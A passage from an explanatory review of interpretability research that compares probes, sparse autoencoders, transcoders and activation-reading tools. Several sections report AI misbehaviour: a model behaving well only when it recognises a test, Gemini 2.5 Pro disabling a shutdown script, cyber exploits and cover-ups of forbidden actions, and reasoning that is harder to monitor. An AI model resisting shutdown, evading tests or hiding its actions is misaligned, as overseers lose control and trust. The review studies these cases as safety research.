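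$$s(h)=\theta\cdot h+b$$

from an activation vector $h$, with $\theta$ and $b$ learned from labelled examples. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations, or subtract from them, to change the model's behaviour. They often find it by taking the difference between activations on two kinds of prompt. They can also change the prompt or read the model's written reasoning. A probe on GPT-2 small's residual stream has 769 parameters, while the decoders of Goodfire's CLT for the same model have about 2.9 billion.

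### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, at first trying mainly to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says the first half of that year taught him little about whether SAEs were useful. The team then tried SAEs on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and published the results in 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*.

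A sparse SAE probe replaces the activation vector with the activations of a small set $S$ of features:

$$s_{\text{SAE}}(h)=\sum_{i\in S}c_i\,z_i+b$$

The researchers expected a probe made of a few readable features to generalise better to unfamiliar data. If all the harmful requests in the training data were short, for example, an ordinary probe might partly learn to detect short requests. The readable probe should be less prone to this, and a person could inspect it and remove a feature for length. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this prediction seems to have been mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). Because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

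The algebra suggests two possible reasons. If $\epsilon$ is the SAE's reconstruction error, an ordinary probe's score is

$$\theta\cdot h+b=\theta\cdot b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_i z_i\,(\theta\cdot d_i)+\theta\cdot\epsilon+b$$

The sparse probe loses any information in $\epsilon$ and in the features outside $S$. Feature splitting could increase the loss from excluded features. Suppose an SAE has separate features for requests about drugs, weapons and fraud. A sparse probe trained on drug and weapon requests would probably leave out the fraud feature, whereas an ordinary probe trained on the same requests may learn a direction that all three kinds share.

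SAEs did better when researchers didn't know what to look for. Nanda and colleagues credit them with helping to find a model's hidden goal and its representations of entities it does or doesn't recognize. Nanda says SAEs perform worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

Probes need labelled examples, so a decomposition might still be the best choice when there are none, but the model's own neurons are a competing option. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes choosing neurons in open models by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. Without any training, these neurons mostly beat keyword and similarity searches at spotting harmful text, though classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better. The neurons also steered the models about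 as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

DeepMind's result probably applies to transcoders when the task is detecting a known concept, but it is unclear how much applies beyond that. Like an SAE feature, a transcoder feature is a thresholded reading of an activation vector, and the transcoder keeps only the information used to predict one layer's output. Paulo and colleagues found transcoder features easier to describe than SAE features, but readability was the property DeepMind's team had expected to help. Detection does not use the connections between features, which are the main reason to train a transcoder. Those connections might help with a different task, such as finding out why a model behaved as it did.

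### A model that keeps a secret

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, tried to use those connections. They gave Qwen3-4B instructions that contained a secret word and said it had to stay hidden, then asked the model for the word. They counted an answer as deceptive if it withheld the word. This is an unusual use of "deceptive", because a model that withholds the word is following its instructions and need not say anything false.

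The researchers drew attribution graphs with per-layer transcoders, started from words such as "private" and "hidden", and traced the edges to features related to secrecy or negation. They kept a feature only if changing its activation reversed the model's choice. This gave 112 features. They then took the ten that appeared most often across 100 prompts and changed all ten at once, either adding or subtracting five times the original activation:

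| New activation | Withheld answers that became revealing | Revealing answers that became withholding |
|---|---|---|
| −4 times the original | 100% | 0% |
| 6 times the original | 50% | 21% |

The first row fits the claim that these features cause the model to keep the secret. The second row is hard to reconcile with it, because strengthening the features made the model reveal the word in half the cases where it had withheld it. A change this large may disrupt the model's ability to follow the instruction. Lim and colleagues tried no other strengths.

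They also used the circuit to pick two features, "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", with unusually many connections to the others. They compared this pair with all 28 pairs of the other eight features. Suppressing the chosen pair made the model reveal the word in 100% of cases, compared with an average of 45.8% for the other pairs. Strengthening it made the model withhold the word in 17.3% of cases, compared with 3.7%. The circuit therefore helped to choose among features already on the list. The reported p-values are below 0.001, but ranking one pair against 28 others cannot give a p-value below $1/29\approx0.034$, so these values must depend on a further assumption about how the results are distributed.

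All the controls came from the same list of 112 features. The study included no steering vector or probe, so it can't show that transcoders are better than simpler tools at changing or detecting this behaviour. It also doesn't test whether the features are active when a model lies without being told to, which is the case that worries safety researchers most.

Anthropic's study of multiple-choice questions with harmful intent, covered in the section on attention, comes closer to a practical success because it had an objective measure, the model's accuracy. Suppressing one refusal feature restored that accuracy. An ordinary steering vector against refusal might have worked as well, but it could not have shown that refusal draws attention away from the correct answer.

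### Explaining a probe with a circuit

Researchers can also combine probes with transcoders. Suppose a harassment report quotes a toxic message and the model predicts that the platform "removed" it. An ordinary attribution graph shows why the model predicted "removed", but not how it recognised the message as toxic. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, therefore trace the score of a linear probe instead of an output token's score. The rest of the method stays the same because both scores are dot products with the residual stream.

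They trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, and used CLTs to draw two graphs for each prompt, one ending at the probe and one at the next token. Both graphs used the layer where the average probe score rose most steeply. They then removed the features that appeared in only one of the graphs, or in both. The table gives the average probe score after each removal, with the share of prompts on which the predicted token changed in brackets:

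| Model and concept | Original score | Probe-only features removed | Token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.67 (78%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) | 0.08 (17%) |

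For toxicity, both models show a clear separation between features that affect what the probe detects and features that affect the next token. A model can therefore register toxic content without showing it in the next token, which is a good argument for monitoring activations as well as outputs. The evidence for truthfulness is less convincing. In Gemma, the truthfulness score depended mostly on the shared features, and in Llama, removing the probe-only features did not change the score. Palit and colleagues nevertheless describe the effects as consistent across the two models.

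They also tested whether a graph's shape predicts a probe's accuracy. A model made of many small decision trees used 35 properties of the graphs for each concept and layer to predict the probe's accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.08 for guessing from the layer's average accuracy. In layers with accurate probes, a few strongly active features tended to carry most of the influence.

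The correlation may be partly inflated. Palit and colleagues kept all graphs for one concept and layer on the same side of the split between training and test data. But toxicity at layer 13 could be in the training data while toxicity at layer 14 was in the test data, and neighbouring layers have similar activations. Testing on a new concept would be stricter. Anyone with labelled examples can measure a probe's accuracy directly, with far less work than drawing the graphs. The method, which was not meant to produce a better probe, is useful because it shows which features a probe relies on. An auditor could use this to spot a probe that depends on something irrelevant.

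### Two laboratories change course

On 1 December 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to what it called pragmatic interpretability. Nanda and colleagues recommend starting from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, then choosing a proxy task. This is an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards the goal. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first and using complex ones only when those fail.

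Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers computed a steering vector by taking the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being in a test and its activations on prompts about talking to a real user. Subtracting this vector raised the rate to about 8%. SAEs did no better than the steering vector, although researchers had hoped they would find cleaner directions for concepts.

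In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. DeepMind's researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused, because it could not both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to look at its activations.

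These examples show that simple methods can be enough, but both problems were well suited to such methods. Each involved either a concept the researchers could name in advance or reasoning the model wrote down. Nanda and colleagues still see a place for more ambitious work. They say that attribution graphs should be a standard tool for anyone who already has trained CLTs, and that some researchers should continue with basic science.

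One reader of their post objected that nobody can predict how a major discovery will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. Others replied that most progress comes from smaller steps. The team concedes that it might be giving up some breakthroughs, but thinks curiosity-driven work already attracts more researchers than its value warrants. It also acknowledges that proxy tasks can be misleading. A lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test and still miss a careful liar.

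Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main focus had been a long-term effort to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Tools that read activations are becoming more urgent, partly because written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The methods that worked on Gemini's shutdown problem may therefore work less often.

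The other main reason is that models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. To explain such incidents, Anthropic needs to know what the model represented when it acted and which parts of the context influenced it.

The team still does basic science on how models think and generalise, but now describes their cognition at several levels of abstraction. Work on decomposition also continued during the year of the shift, including the May 2026 experiment on whether virtual weights predict a feature's effects. Both laboratories changed course because they judged that other research would help sooner, not because anyone had proved that transcoders can't work.

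### Reading activations in words

Several newer tools translate activations into words without first listing the model's features. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which picks out the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. It averages Jacobians, the matrices of derivatives used earlier to compare transcoders with MLP layers, over many token positions. This gives one fixed linear map for each layer:

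$$M_\ell=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}J_{\ell,n}$$

Some positions have very noisy derivatives, which corrupt the average. Anthropic's October 2026 update describes an improved version, the J++ lens, that sorts the activations into clusters, computes an average $\bar J_{\ell,c}$ for each cluster $c$ and combines them with learned weights:

$$M_\ell^{++}=\sum_c w_c\,\bar J_{\ell,c}$$

In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor results. The J++ lens found intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than the original did.

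A transcoder is meant to account for everything an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, whereas the lens shows which concepts are available at a layer but not which earlier computations produced them. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish the representations a model can report from a much larger amount of automatic processing. The lens could therefore miss computations like the parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku used for addition, which the model did not mention when asked how it had added.

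Anthropic announced activation oracles in December 2025 as language models trained to describe their own activations in natural language. An investigator could ask an oracle whether an activation contains signs that the model represents its situation as a possible test, whereas someone using a transcoder would have to find and interpret the relevant features. But the oracle's answer comes from another computation that nobody has decomposed.

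With a related design, investigators don't need to ask the right question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation vector into a text description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that text. This resembles an SAE, with a written description in place of the list of active features. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than the baselines.

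This is stronger evidence of practical value than either transcoder study, because it includes an audit of a commercial model and a comparison with other methods. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions, so the descriptions may be false even when the reconstruction is accurate, just as a transcoder can give the right outputs through the wrong computation. Yogesh objects in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that the network writing the descriptions can invent the thoughts an investigator is trying to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods for this reason. Causal experiments on features could be one such check.

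### What still needs a mechanism

Goodfire is more hopeful about studying mechanisms. Cammarata argues that if a network's own neurons are readable, researchers can do without a second network and use AI agents to run many experiments on the original. That would remove much of the extra work that makes decompositions compare badly with probes, but it would not by itself show that the resulting explanations are more useful.

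The best reason to expect that these methods could be useful in safety work is that some tasks, such as predicting failures on new kinds of input, require knowing how a model computes its answer. A probe for nested brackets could be perfectly accurate on short lists without indicating that the model would fail on long ones, and a steering vector would not have revealed this either. Gao and colleagues predicted the failure from their circuit.

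Precise editing is another such task. Subtracting a direction changes every computation that uses it, whereas someone who knows which weights store an association can change it and leave most others alone, as in the edit that swapped the abbreviations for numpy and pandas. In the emoticon experiment, however, fine-tuning worked better than the hand edit once it had enough examples.
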